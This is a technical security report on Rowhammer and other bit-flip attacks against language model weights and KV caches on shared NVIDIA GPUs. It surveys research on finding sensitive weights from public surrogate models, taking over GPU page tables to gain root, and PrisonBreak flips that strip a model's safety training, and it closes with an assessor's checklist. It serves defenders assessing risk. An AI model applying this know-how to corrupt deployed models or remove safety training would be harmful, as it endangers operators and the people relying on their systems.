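An attacker can look up the architecture of an open model. Google DeepMind offers its Gemma 4 family for download in five sizes, and anyone can open the configuration file that comes with the weights. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* uses this file to report that the 31B version has 60 layers, an embedding width of 5,376 (how many numbers represent each token as it passes between layers) and a feed-forward width of 21,504 (the number of units in the middle of one part of each layer). Hosting companies may also name the exact model they serve. For example, the model identifier in Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* contains the family, generation and size.

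The attacker assumed in *Invisible Hands* is realistic for a hospital that fine-tunes an open model but not for the leading closed models. Declining to name its base model would help the hospital a little, but there are few popular open models of a given size, and an attacker could prepare for several. Keeping an architecture secret isn't a complete defence either. Almalky and colleagues cite *Cache Telepathy* (2020), a paper on learning a network's architecture by observing hardware that the network shares with the attacker.

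### A shared base and a shared architecture

An attacker who knows only the victim model's architecture downloads a public model with the same architecture to study. How much the public model reveals about the victim depends on whether the victim was derived from it. The literature tends not to distinguish these two cases.

In the first case, the owner fine-tuned the same model that the attacker has downloaded. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, and an attacker who wants to cause crude damage hardly needs to know how far. Suppose a weight in FP16 has moved from 0.5 to 0.51. Flipping its top exponent bit now gives about 33,400, where it would have given 32,768 before fine-tuning, and either value could dominate the layer's output. A precise backdoor tolerates less change in the weights. OneFlip, for example, lost most of its average success after the victim models had a few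 more rounds of training.

In the second case, somebody has trained the victim from scratch on the same architecture, with different random starting values. The two models then have weights in the same places, but a weight's place says little about what it does. A simplified layer shows why. Let *x* be the input, *W*₁ and *W*₂ two tables of weights, and *f* a function applied separately to each unit in the middle:

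y = W₂ f(W₁x).

Now shuffle the middle units with a permutation *P*, and rearrange both tables to match. The output is

W₂Pᵀ f(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP f(W₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x) = y,

because *f* treats every unit alike and *P*ᵀ undoes the shuffle. Every ordering of the units gives the same model, and training from a random start settles on one of them by chance. Each layer of Gemma 4 31B has 21,504 such units. Even if a second training run happened to learn exactly the same units, a particular one would land in the same position about once in 21,504 tries. Layers do have a fixed order, so an attacker might still learn which layers tend to be fragile. They would have much less reason to trust a list of individual weights.

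The published experiments do not test this second case. All the victims in *CacheTrap* are fine-tuned versions of the public model that the attacker studied. Almalky and colleagues describe tests of six public models on several datasets, but no victim that was separately fine-tuned or trained. Their results may well carry over to fine-tuned models, but neither paper demonstrated enough to call the requirement "architecture only".

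Whether the owner started from public weights therefore matters more to an assessor than the architecture. The leading closed models don't appear to have a public base. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. Google DeepMind states the same for Gemini 3 Pro. In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the corresponding entry for Claude Opus 5 is "Not applicable". Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, which outsiders cannot download.

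Lengthy further training of a public model falls somewhere between the two cases. Months of training on new text may move the weights far from the public ones. The owner can measure this change by comparing the private weights with the public ones, but an outsider cannot.

### From a weight's number to its place in memory

An attacker who has the right base model and has worked out which weights to corrupt has only a list of those weights' positions in a public file. They still need to learn how the operator has arranged the model in memory, and four choices affect that arrangement.

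The number format determines where each weight sits within a block and which of its bits does the most damage if corrupted. A base model often circulates in several formats. For example, NVIDIA (2026) released its own version of Gemma 4 26B in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, in April. The millionth weight in a block begins about two million bytes in at 16 bits per weight, but only about half a million bytes in at 4 bits, before counting the scale factors stored with the weights.

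Operators shard large models, which means they split the weights across several GPUs. A 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits, for example, is too big for one 80-gigabyte GPU. The operator may put whole layers on different GPUs, or cut each layer into strips and give every GPU a strip. A co-tenant who shares only one of the GPUs could reach only some of the weights on their list. A small model like the hospital's fits on one GPU, so it doesn't have this protection.

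The layout of the weights in memory can also depend on the serving engine, the program that loads and runs the model. Engines can merge separate tables of weights or rearrange them for speed, so the order in memory may differ from the order in the file. The same weights can run on more than one engine. For example, the page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* has instructions for both SGLang and Docker Model Runner.

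Finally, the location of a block of weights in memory depends on what the engine loaded before it and what else was already in memory. A restart can change both.

Almalky and colleagues assume in one sentence that an attacker can recover the weights' locations with existing methods. The two papers they cite for this date from 2018 and 2020 and concern ordinary computer memory, not GPUs. Still, relying too heavily on the difficulty of locating the weights would be a mistake. Many operators run a popular engine with its default settings, and an attacker who rents the same kind of card can see how that engine arranges the same public model. This makes the layout easier to guess, even if it doesn't reveal the physical location.

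### Grading a deployment

An assessor can work through the following questions with the model owner and the operator. The first two usually decide most of the grade.

1. Are any of the weights in memory identical to a public file? They are if the operator serves an open model unchanged, or freezes one and trains only an add-on. Treat the attacker as white-box for those weights.
2. If none are identical, did the owner start from a public model? After a short fine-tune, assume that the attacker has a close surrogate. After training from scratch, assume at most that they know the architecture.
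3. Could an outsider identify the base model or the architecture? Check model identifiers, documentation, research papers and job advertisements.
4. Can other customers open the same stored copy of the weights? Groan depends on this, and it can happen where a platform keeps one library of models for everyone.
5. Who can send the model inputs, and what do they get back? Labels alone were enough for Groan to build its stand-in.
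6. Could the attacker get similar data? Photographs of traffic are easy to find, and patient notes much less so.
7. Are the number format, the serving engine and the number of GPUs public, or simply the defaults?

Question 1 needs to be asked again after any security incident, because an intruder who took over the GPU might have copied the private weights and would then no longer need grey-box methods.

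The hospital fine-tuned an open model, so an attacker who can identify the base model has a close surrogate. Only the hospital's doctors can use the assistant, and its patient records are private, so an attack like Groan would be very hard to prepare. But an attacker who only wants to ruin the answers can choose which bits to corrupt without queries or patient data.

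## Finding sensitive weights without the victim's copy

An attacker who can flip a few bits in the hospital's model but doesn't know which ones matter will usually achieve very little. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit at a time in three open models while the models answered 13 sets of test questions. The models had 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, stored in FP16. Flips in the weights lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice sets by at most two points, averaged over the three models. Accuracy fell further on one programming set, from 42.4% to 37.4%. A wrong weight is used to compute every word of an answer, so it has more chances to spoil a long program than a one-letter reply.

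These averages probably combine a few ruined answers with many unaffected ones. A random flip in an FP16 weight hits the top exponent bit one time in 16. Huang and colleagues found that a few exponent bits account for most of the damage.

### Random flips against chosen flips

*Rotated Robustness* gives the clearest comparison of random and targeted bit flips, using models with 8-bit weights. In each of 1,000 random trials, every bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, which flipped about 15.5 million bits per trial in Llama-2-7B. The researchers counted a model as broken when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose above 100. A healthy 7B model scores well under 20. Llama-2-7B broke in one of the 1,000 trials and Qwen2.5-7B in 34. When the researchers used the exact weights to search for which bits to flip, 2 to 18 flips were enough to break each of the eight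 models they tested.

Those random-flip figures don't apply to FP16 models, because about a million of the 15.5 million flips would hit top exponent bits. But for 8-bit models, they show how much the attack depends on knowing which bits to flip.

The rare failures are useful because they show what makes a weight sensitive. In a small model with 125 million weights, the researchers traced some of the failures back to single bits. The weights concerned all multiplied the same input, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The arithmetic explains the rest. If a flip changes a weight by Δw, and the input to that weight is x, the layer's output changes by

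Δy = x · Δw.

If an 8-bit weight has a scale factor of 0.01, flipping its sign bit changes it by 1.28. That change moves the output by about 0.26 when the input is 0.2 and by 7.68 when the input is 6.

Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers, and outliers are the unusually large ones. Outliers tend to appear in the same places whatever the text, so an attacker may be able to find the sensitive weights in advance. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that deleting a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write. For *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) ran 1,000 random passages through a one-billion-weight model and looked for the weights behind the largest activation spikes. Nine weights stood out in every passage.

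### A study to treat with caution

In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the most alarming claims about single flips. They studied models in GGUF, a file format popular for running quantised models on ordinary computers. Their program ranked bits by how far each flip would shift the model's predictions, then kept 15, five each for causing factual errors, weak reasoning and harmful answers. The models' average accuracy was 5.2% after the flips meant to produce harmful answers, compared with 57.3% after random flips.

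However, the experiment is hard to interpret. The paper attributes these results to single bits, but it describes a set-up in which bits in each group were flipped in units of 500. The text also gives a figure for the output layer that the table lists for a different part of the model. The finding that chosen bits do far more harm than random ones agrees with the other research, but an assessor shouldn't rely on the percentages.

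Yan and colleagues also report that larger models are sturdier. After 5,000 flips, accuracy was 4.8% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 58.4% for one with 70 billion. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, saw no such pattern when they chose the bits carefully. They found 40 bits in a 14-billion-weight model that could each push its accuracy below chance, and only 15 in a 4-billion-weight model from the same family. The two results needn't conflict, because extra weights dilute the effect of a fixed number of scattered flips but don't help if one well-chosen flip is enough.

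### What the white-box searches need

White-box searches usually start from each weight's gradient. Multiplying this by the change that a bit flip would cause gives a forecast of the damage:

expected damage ≈ |gradient| × |Δw|.

A gradient gives only a rough estimate of the damage from a bit flip, because it describes small changes and a flip can be a large one. So the attacker tests the most promising flips on their own copy of the model, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats the process if one flip isn't enough. This requires the exact weights and some sample inputs.

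GenBFA, the search algorithm in *AttentionBreaker*, finds a sensitive layer, then narrows the search to a few weights within it. *BitFlipScope* recounts that three bit flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights from 67.3% to zero.

SBFA also requires the altered weight to stay within the range of values already found in its layer, so that it doesn't look out of place or make the program fail with a numerical error. Guo and colleagues used 200 examples to compute gradients and another 100 to test the flips. On seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, one flip was usually enough. The attack succeeded in every test on 16-bit models, and in 11 of 14 tests when the researchers confined it to the 8-bit weights of quantised models. Many of the models scored 0% on four-choice questions after the attack. Guessing would score 25%, so they had probably stopped giving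 usable answers.

SilentStriker has similar requirements. Almalky and colleagues say it needs weights, gradients, and either sample data or knowledge of what the victim uses the model for. They also say the earlier attacks on language models generally succeed within tens of bit flips.

The flip counts in these papers measure how many flips a particular search needed, not how robust the model is. SBFA used one flip on the Llama 3 model where GenBFA used three. A poor choice of bits can also make a fragile model look robust. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 500 flips, all in sign bits, left a small model with 94% accuracy at judging whether reviews were favourable. Their own search reduced the same model's accuracy to zero with one flip.

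These searches take little compute for an attacker who has the weights. The SBFA search took about 18 minutes for the 14-billion-weight model on a single A100. A hospital can prevent such searches by keeping its weights private, unless a public model is an adequate substitute.

### Two scores in place of a gradient

In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky and colleagues try to find sensitive weights using a public model in place of the victim's copy. They replace the gradient with two scores that an attacker can compute by running ordinary text through this surrogate.

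To choose a layer, the search scores each one by comparing the standard deviation of the activations going in with that of the activations coming out. If the standard deviation is 1 going in, a layer scores 0.2 if it is 1.2 coming out and 8 if it is 9. The search concentrates on the layer with the highest score because damage there is expected to grow as it passes to later layers.

The other score ranks the weights inside that layer by multiplying each weight's size by the typical size of its input. It comes from pruning, in which engineers shrink a model by deleting the weights it can spare, which are those with low scores. An attacker can use the same score to find the weights that rank highest. For example, a weight of 0.5 with an input around 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.05 with an input around 6 scores 0.3, so the attacker would choose the second weight even though it is a tenth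 of the size.

Neither score is exact, so the search also tries flips in the top-ranked weights on the surrogate, keeps the most harmful one and continues until the surrogate is reduced to guessing or stops getting worse. The result is a list of positions to corrupt in the victim. (A defender could draw up the same list to decide which weights to guard.)

The phrase "without knowledge of gradients, data, and weights" in the paper's subtitle refers only to those of the victim. The attacker still uses the surrogate's full set of weights and a set of public questions, because the second score includes each weight's size and the activity depends on real text.

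Independent evidence supports taking activity into account. In five models, Subramanian and colleagues deleted the one to six weights that Yu and colleagues had identified from activation spikes, and all five models collapsed. When they deleted the largest weights in the same kind of layer in five other models, they measured no effect. Size alone was a poor guide even in a model known to have fragile weights, since one of those five was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which Guo and colleagues found 52 bits that could each ruin the model's score on a general-knowledge test.

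### How well the flips worked

Almalky and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion weights. They ran the search on a single public set of easy science questions, then measured the damage on other tests. In models stored at 8 bits, 16 or fewer bit flips wrecked text generation and reduced multiple-choice accuracy to about the level of guessing.

They report 4-bit results for four of the models. The test in the table is MMLU, a set of four-choice questions covering 57 subjects.

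| 4-bit model | Flips | MMLU before | MMLU after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 39.5% | 23.5% | 13.8 | 665 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 41.4% | 24.7% | 16.9 | 236,807 |
| Llama-2-13B | 12 | 50.1% | 23.7% | 11.4 | 4,074 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | 56.9% | 22.9% | 13.8 | 139 |

Guessing among four choices would score 25%. Llama-2-7B's drop looks small because it started not far above that, but the perplexity figure leaves little doubt that one flip broke the model. We can't conclude that Mistral is safer because it took 24 flips, since Subramanian and colleagues destroyed a slightly earlier version of Mistral-7B by deleting one weight. Deleting a weight has a different effect from flipping one of its bits, but a better search might well need fewer than 24 flips.

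To make the model give a chosen answer, the attacker also needed the test questions. With answer C as the target, Almalky and colleagues report success rates of 100% for Llama-2-7B after 2 flips, about 90% for Mistral-7B after 4, and about 90% for Llama 3 8B after 10. They seem to have measured success on the same test questions they used to choose the flips, so these rates are probably too high. They also define success as the share of target-class questions that the model gets wrong, so a model that never answered C would score 100%, even though the attack is meant to steer it towards C. This evidence is too weak to show that somebody without the hospital's data could make its assistant recommend a particular drug.

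The paper lists lower memory use as another advantage, but gives inconsistent figures for it. One table shows memory use 8 to 10 times lower than that of earlier attacks. Another shows about 34 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B, half the 68 gigabytes used by earlier attacks. Half is more believable for a 16-bit model, because an eightfold reduction would leave 8.5 gigabytes, and the paper estimates that the weights alone take up 16. The discrepancy makes little difference to an assessor, because Guo and colleagues ran a full gradient search on one 80-gigabyte card, which anyone can rent.

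### What the experiments vary

The important claim in *Invisible Hands* is that a list of weights found on one model will also work on a victim with different weights. The paper says the list stays the same after fine-tuning, but the experiments meant to show this vary something else.

Almalky and colleagues repeated the search with four public datasets and found nearly the same weights each time. The lists differed noticeably only for the 13-billion-weight Llama model, and even then the first two weights were the same. They also showed that flips found with one dataset ruin the model's performance on the others. This is good evidence that an attacker who only wants to cause general damage doesn't need the hospital's patient notes.

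It is much weaker evidence about the hospital's weights. A flip that destroys a model's ability to produce sensible text should harm performance on every task, and white-box attacks also have this effect. Guo and colleagues found a harmful flip using general-knowledge questions, and it also took two models to 0% on judging reviews and on school mathematics. In both papers, the model that broke was the same one that had been searched. *Invisible Hands* also reports no flips in real memory and relies on others' work for that step.

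The claim could still be true. Subramanian and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the sizes of the sensitive weights in one model by just 0.03% on average. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. The change was small largely because the add-ons were attached to other parts of the model and couldn't have changed most of the sensitive weights. But many owners fine-tune this way, and where the sensitive weights are unchanged from the public model, the attacker doesn't need the list to transfer.

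### A transfer test on the KV cache

CacheTrap, by some of the same researchers, does use victims with different weights, but it targets the KV cache. Al Nahian and colleagues chose a layer in the same way as *Invisible Hands*, then ranked the numbers the layer keeps in the cache by their typical size. They did this on public models, using 100 sample questions from a dataset the victim hadn't trained on.

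They made 20 victim models by fine-tuning five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on each of four question-answering datasets. They then flipped one bit in the cache while a victim was handling a question and counted how often it gave the answer they wanted. Across the 95 combinations of model, dataset and forced answer, the lowest success rate was 97.1%, and 85 combinations reached 100%. In the one model for which the researchers report the comparison, two different datasets led to the same positions, and fine-tuning barely changed the pattern of large and small values in the cache.

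Some of this success may come from choosing the best candidate after testing. For each answer, the researchers used the public model to pick several promising positions, then reported whichever worked best on the victim's test questions. A real attacker wouldn't know which one to choose. This may not matter much, since in one case they found 17 positions that each worked at least 98% of the time. All the tasks also had a short list of possible answers, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could steer a paragraph of free text.

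Al Nahian and colleagues then tested a flip on a real RTX A6000. They report that they flipped the top exponent bit of the chosen number and forced the answer every time. But the one repeatable flip they document in detail is in the fraction part of a 16-bit number, where it would hardly change the value. It supports the claim that bits on this card can flip, but doesn't by itself confirm the whole attack.

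It is less clear how far the result applies to weights. It does suggest that fine-tuning leaves a model's outliers in place, which *Invisible Hands* requires. But cache entries are short-lived, so the attacker has to corrupt them at the right moment. Cache corruption also differs in reach. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) flipped cache bits in software, and the damage could reach only requests that began with the same text as the corrupted block. The researchers reported this to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026, but the maintainers declined the report because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

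### Weights that differ

The best evidence on weights comes from *PrisonBreak* (2024), the attack that removes a model's safety training. Most of its experiments are white-box, but in one the researchers found the bits to flip using one model and flipped the same positions in another. The paper calls this setting black-box, but it is grey-box in this report's terms because the attacker relies on knowing which public model is related to the victim.

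| Model searched | Model attacked | What the two have in common | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B before its final alignment training | Finished Tulu 3 8B | Everything except that final training | 70.4% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Architecture and pre-training | 49.1% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Architecture | 19.5% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2 7B | Training procedure, but not architecture | 16.4% |

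The attack's success seems to depend mostly on whether the two models share pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. When they did, the attack using borrowed positions achieved 81% and 56% of what a white-box attack did. It mostly failed when they didn't, and even the low figures in those cases may overstate its effect, since a model can comply with some harmful requests without any flips.

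The two Vicuna models are the most informative pair because they have the same architecture but come from separate pre-training runs, the case that both *Invisible Hands* and CacheTrap leave out. As the shuffling argument would predict, when models are trained separately, an attacker can learn little about what a weight does from its position. One pair of models isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against the idea that "architecture only" is enough.

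The hospital's model, fine-tuned from a public one, is closer to the Tulu case. An assessor should therefore assume that an attacker can find sensitive weights in it without a copy, and that the flips will work somewhat less well than they did on the public model. The size of the drop probably depends on the attacker's aim. Removing a model's refusals without changing the rest of its behaviour takes precision, and in these tests the borrowed flips changed ordinary accuracy by less than two points. Wrecking a model takes less precision, so an assessor should not treat 70% as the limit for crude damage.

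Quantisation could bring the hospital's stored weights even closer to the public ones. If a 4-bit format uses a scale factor of 0.1, it stores both 0.50 and 0.51 as 5. A light fine-tune that moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.51 would leave the hospital's stored value the same as the public one. This won't hold for every weight, and the scale factors may also change.

### An experiment that would settle it

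In the missing test for weights, researchers would run the search on a public model and write down the list of flips, including how many they intend to make, before touching any victim. Fixing the list in advance prevents them from choosing candidates after seeing which ones work.

They would then apply the list to victim models at increasing distances from the public model: one fine-tuned with add-ons merged into its weights, one with every weight fine-tuned on private records, one trained for months on new text, and one trained from scratch on the same architecture from a different random start. Each would need to be in the number format an operator would use in practice. Measuring how far the weights had moved in each case would let owners compare their own models with these victims.

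Two comparisons would make the results meaningful. A white-box search on each victim would show the most damage an attacker could hope to do. Flipping the same kind of bit in randomly chosen weights from the same layer would show how much damage comes from the bit rather than the choice of weight. Without this second comparison, a list of weights could appear to transfer when almost any list would have worked, especially in FP16, where flipping a top exponent bit can do harm in many places.

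The last step would be to repeat part of the test with real bit flips on a shared GPU. Only some memory cells can flip, so an attacker might be able to use only two or three positions from a list of 20, or none. If the list did no better than random weights on models trained from scratch, their owners would not need to worry that a published architecture helps attackers find sensitive weights. If the list still worked after months of further training, keeping the weights private would give little protection to owners who started from a public model.

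## Reaching and changing the memory that holds the weights

To do harm with a list of sensitive weights, an attacker has to change those weights in the memory that the hospital's model runs from. The attacker must be able to run code on the hardware that holds the weights, have a way to change memory that belongs to someone else, and hit a bit that matters. Many papers demonstrate one or two of these conditions and assume the rest, so an assessor should check each one separately.

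On a time-sliced GPU, a co-tenant can run code on the hardware the hospital uses by paying for a share of it. The hospital's doctors can't, because they only send text. The co-tenant can then use Rowhammer to change the hospital's memory. But Rowhammer flips only weak cells, whose locations differ on every card, so an attacker may flip many bits and still miss the ones on their list.

Since July 2025, five papers have reported Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of NVIDIA graphics cards. The attacks start from a program without administrator rights. They differ in how many bits they flip and how the attacker uses the flips.

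### Eight flips on one card

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits on a separate graphics card, an RTX A6000 with ECC off. They searched four of its 384 memory banks, which are blocks of rows that share some circuitry, and found eight flips. The four banks hold about half a gigabyte, so the rate was about 16 flips per gigabyte.

Eight bit flips were enough for the researchers to corrupt another user's image classifiers on a time-shared card. A single flip cut accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, and all five models they tested fell below 1%. The weights were in FP16, and the researchers targeted the top exponent bit. They also had to get the victim's weights to land on a weak cell, which they did by influencing how the system allocated memory.

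GPUHammer had only eight bit flips to choose from, so it can hardly have needed one exact weight, and presumably many weights in those classifiers would have worked. It is therefore good evidence that a co-tenant can change somebody else's weights, but weaker evidence that a co-tenant could change a particular one. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues also count PrisonBreak among the earlier uses of GPU Rowhammer.

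### From one flip to the whole card

The next three papers, presented in the same conference session in 2026, describe attacks on a GPU's page tables rather than on the weights. Page tables record which part of the physical memory each program's addresses lead to, and they stop one customer's program from reading another's data. They are stored in the same memory chips as everything else. If an attacker can flip the right bit in their own page table, they can rewrite the table and then read or write any memory on the card.

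Hu, Brown and colleagues did this in *GDDRHammer* on an A6000 with ECC off. Once they had found a suitable flip, the attack took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials and gave them access to all of the GPU's and host's memory. In their demonstration, the victim program printed the address of its secret, so they didn't have to search for it. That shortcut matters little for an attack on a language model, because several gigabytes of weights are much easier to find than a short password.

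Hu and colleagues also tested far more cards than anyone before them, and found flips on 16 of 17 A6000s but on none of eight RTX 6000 cards from the newer Ada generation. The vulnerable cards ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte, a 17-fold difference between cards of the same model. GPUHammer's published method produced an average of 44 flips per gigabyte on the same 16 cards. This independently confirms the original result and suggests that the first card tested was less prone to flips than most.

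*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, reports over 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card. This attack too needed only one suitable flip to read and write all of the GPU's memory. With the IOMMU off, it could also reach the host's memory and gain root access, which gives full control of the machine.

GDDRHammer also needs the IOMMU off to reach the host. Servers commonly have it off. Press coverage quoted in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) gives this as the default in the BIOS, the settings a computer starts up with. The hospital's weights on the card are exposed whether the IOMMU is on or off.

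GPUBreach gained root with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU still lets the GPU write to a small area of host memory that belongs to the GPU's driver, the privileged software that controls the card. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver uses values from that area without checking them, so an attacker who controls the GPU can supply false ones. The attack assumes that the attacker has another way to learn where the operating system keeps its data.

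GPUBreach found 34 bit flips in six memory banks of an A6000 with ECC off, nine of them usable for the attack. Finding each usable flip took about three hours, after which the attacker could gain access to all of the card's memory in less than 20 seconds. The attack works when programs take turns on the card and also under MPS. It doesn't work when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, because a memory feature it relies on is off in that setup. The researchers had not tested the attack on MIG partitions. They produced real flips on only one card, which the conference's reviewers noted as a limitation.

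### A thousand times more flips

For about a year, these attacks produced few bit flips. GPUThor, a 2026 attack from the Toronto group behind GPUHammer and GPUBreach, produces far more. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues measured 72,768 flips per gigabyte on an RTX A4000, 75,024 on an A4500, 114,488 on an A6000 and 377,552 on an A5000. The best attacks on ordinary DDR4 server memory reach about 550,000.

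The paper's headline figure, 23,500 times more flips than GPUHammer, compares an A5000 with a different card that is much more resistant to bit flips. When the researchers ran both methods on the same four cards, the new one produced between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips as GPUHammer. That improvement came from better software rather than weaker memory.

The more bits an attacker can flip, the less time the attack takes on the victim's card. The attacker has to search for flips on that card, because another card of the same model has its weak cells in different places. With GPUHammer's method, finding a usable flip and taking over the page tables took almost 22 hours on the A6000 and nearly 7 hours on the A4000. With GPUThor, it took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes on all four cards. A co-tenant who rents a share of a GPU for a single job could now have enough time to do this.

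### With error correction on

Until GPUThor, ECC stopped every known Rowhammer attack on GPUs because nearly all the flips were single-bit errors, which it could repair. GPUThor flips enough bits that some fall close together. In tests with ECC off, two bits flipped in the same 16 bytes at 387 places across the four cards, and three bits did at two places, both on the A5000.

They then turned on ECC, which they could do only on the A6000 because they owned it. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, about one an hour. Each such error forces a reset. Allowing about 18 minutes per reset, the researchers estimate that a sustained attack would put the machine out of service for 5.5 hours a day. The hospital would lose its assistant for long stretches, but its doctors would not be reading corrupted answers.

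The researchers also gained root. The one silent error they found, in which three bits had flipped, was enough to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, they could also use 26 of the 94 detected errors, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it stops the programs, which is long enough for the attack.

ECC still made the attack much harder. Preparation on the A6000 took about four days with ECC, compared with about a minute without it, although the final stage took less than two minutes. The researchers also had the machine to themselves. On a shared card, other customers' programs would use memory and change where data is placed, and nobody in these five papers gained root under those conditions with ECC on.

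| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | ECC | IOMMU | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Irrelevant | Changed bits in another user's model |
| GeForge | 18 | Off | Off, to reach the host | All GPU and host memory, and root |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | On | All GPU memory, and root |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Off | Off, to reach the host | All GPU and host memory |
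| GPUThor | 114,488 with ECC off | Off or on | On; off for some flips when ECC is on | All GPU memory, and root |

### The odds of hitting one particular bit

Suppose the attacker leaves the page tables alone and wants to flip one exact bit in the hospital's weights. The GPU normally hands out memory in pages of 2 megabytes, and the bit has a fixed position, or offset, within its page. The attacker needs a physical page with a weak cell at that same offset, and then has to get the hospital's weights to land there. If weak cells fall evenly over all positions, the number of suitable pages to expect is

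suitable pages = (flips per GB × GB of memory) ÷ (bits in a page).

A 2-megabyte page has 16,777,216 bits. At GPUHammer's density of 16 weak cells per gigabyte, a 48-gigabyte card has 768 weak cells and an average of about 0.00005 suitable pages, so roughly one card in 22,000 would have one. At GPUThor's density for the A6000, the card has about 5.5 million weak cells and an average of 0.33 suitable pages, which means about a 28% chance of having at least one.

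The expected number of matches is proportional to the number of bits that would work, so having 20 usable bits instead of one gives the attacker 20 times as many. Needing several bits at once is much harder, especially when they are in the same page, because one physical page must then be weak at every required position.

| What the attacker needs | Suitable pages at GPUHammer's density | Suitable pages at GPUThor's density |
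|---|---|---|
| One exact bit | 0.00005 | 0.33 |
| Any one of 20 bits | 0.0009 | 6.6 |
| Two exact bits in the same page | Practically none | 0.000004 |

Bits in different pages are easier to flip, because each can have its own physical page. At GPUThor's density, the chance of finding a suitable page for every bit is about 8% for two such bits and about 0.2% for five, so the flip counts in the search papers matter a great deal. Almalky and colleagues broke a 4-bit Llama-2-7B with one flip, which might be feasible. They used 24 flips on Mistral-7B, which would not be feasible unless the attacker had many alternatives for each.

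A good grey-box search also helps here because it gives the attacker more positions to match to a weak cell. An attacker who knows 20 positions that would each ruin the model has a realistic chance of a match. With only one such position, the attacker probably has to find another card. Crude damage to FP16 models is easier still. One bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, so even with GPUHammer's 768 weak cells, about 48 would line up with a top exponent bit in a page full of FP16 weights.

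The assumption that flips fall evenly seems reasonable, at least over short distances. Across the four A6000 banks that GPUThor tested with ECC off, the researchers found 53 pairs of flips that landed in the same 16 bytes, close to the roughly 48 expected if flips were scattered at random.

Other simplifications probably make the odds look too good for the attacker:

- They assume a complete map of the card's weak cells. Lin and colleagues spent 24 hours on each bank, and at that pace 384 banks would take more than a year, though an attacker could search several at once.
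- They let the weights land anywhere on the card. In practice, the attacker has to control the neighbouring rows, and the hospital's model may not move at all while it is serving.
- A weak cell usually flips in only one direction, so the bit has to hold the right value beforehand.

The last point may not protect the hospital much. Hu and colleagues found that 347 of 379 flips on one A6000 turned a 0 into a 1. That is the harmful direction for the top exponent bit of almost all FP16 weights, because the bit is 0 whenever the weight lies between −2 and 2.

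With ECC on, directly corrupting a chosen weight becomes nearly impossible again. One silent error in half a gigabyte would mean about 96 on the whole card, each leaving roughly four wrong bits. An attacker who needs to flip one exact bit could then expect about 0.00002 suitable pages, even fewer than in GPUHammer with ECC off. This estimate rests on a single error, but it would have to be too low by a factor of thousands for the attack to be practical.

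### Why page tables change the odds

This arithmetic does not protect the hospital from an attack on the page tables. A page table repeats the same kind of entry, and a flip at many positions within each entry would work, so a usable flip is much easier to find. GPUBreach could use nine of 34 flips, and Hu and colleagues could use 9.2% of theirs. Neither attack needed a weak cell to line up with a particular weight.

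After that, the attacker no longer needs Rowhammer and can write any value to any weight on the card. Changing 68 bits is hardly more work than changing one, which removes the main obstacle to the robot attack in *FlipVLA*.

ECC doesn't help against these later changes either. It detects bits that have changed since the last write, but here the attacker writes the wrong weight to memory, and the hardware computes new check bits that match it.

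An attacker who only wants to ruin a model's answers may not need to change its weights. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues changed one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for the matrix arithmetic used in neural networks, while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their speed changed by less than 7%. The weights remained correct, so comparing them with a trusted copy would not have detected the attack. Lin and colleagues found the instruction by searching on one classifier, and changing it also worked on the other four, so this attack requires less knowledge of the victim's model than one that relies on a list of sensitive weights.

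### From grey-box to white-box

An attacker who can read all of the GPU's memory can also copy the hospital's weights, which gives them white-box access however carefully the hospital has guarded its file. Lin and colleagues tested this on language models with about 7 billion weights, running in a long-lived serving process. A complete copy of about 16 gigabytes took a minute and a half.

They then compared simple statistics of each layer, such as the average weight, with those of the public models Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. This took about 15 minutes and correctly identified the family of every fine-tuned version they tried. Someone who could read the card's memory could therefore identify the family of a hospital's base model even if the hospital had declined to name it.

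The researchers left rebuilding a working private model for later work. Relying on that step being hard would be unwise, because the attacker knows the architecture and can run the same public model in the same serving program and see how its weights are laid out in memory.

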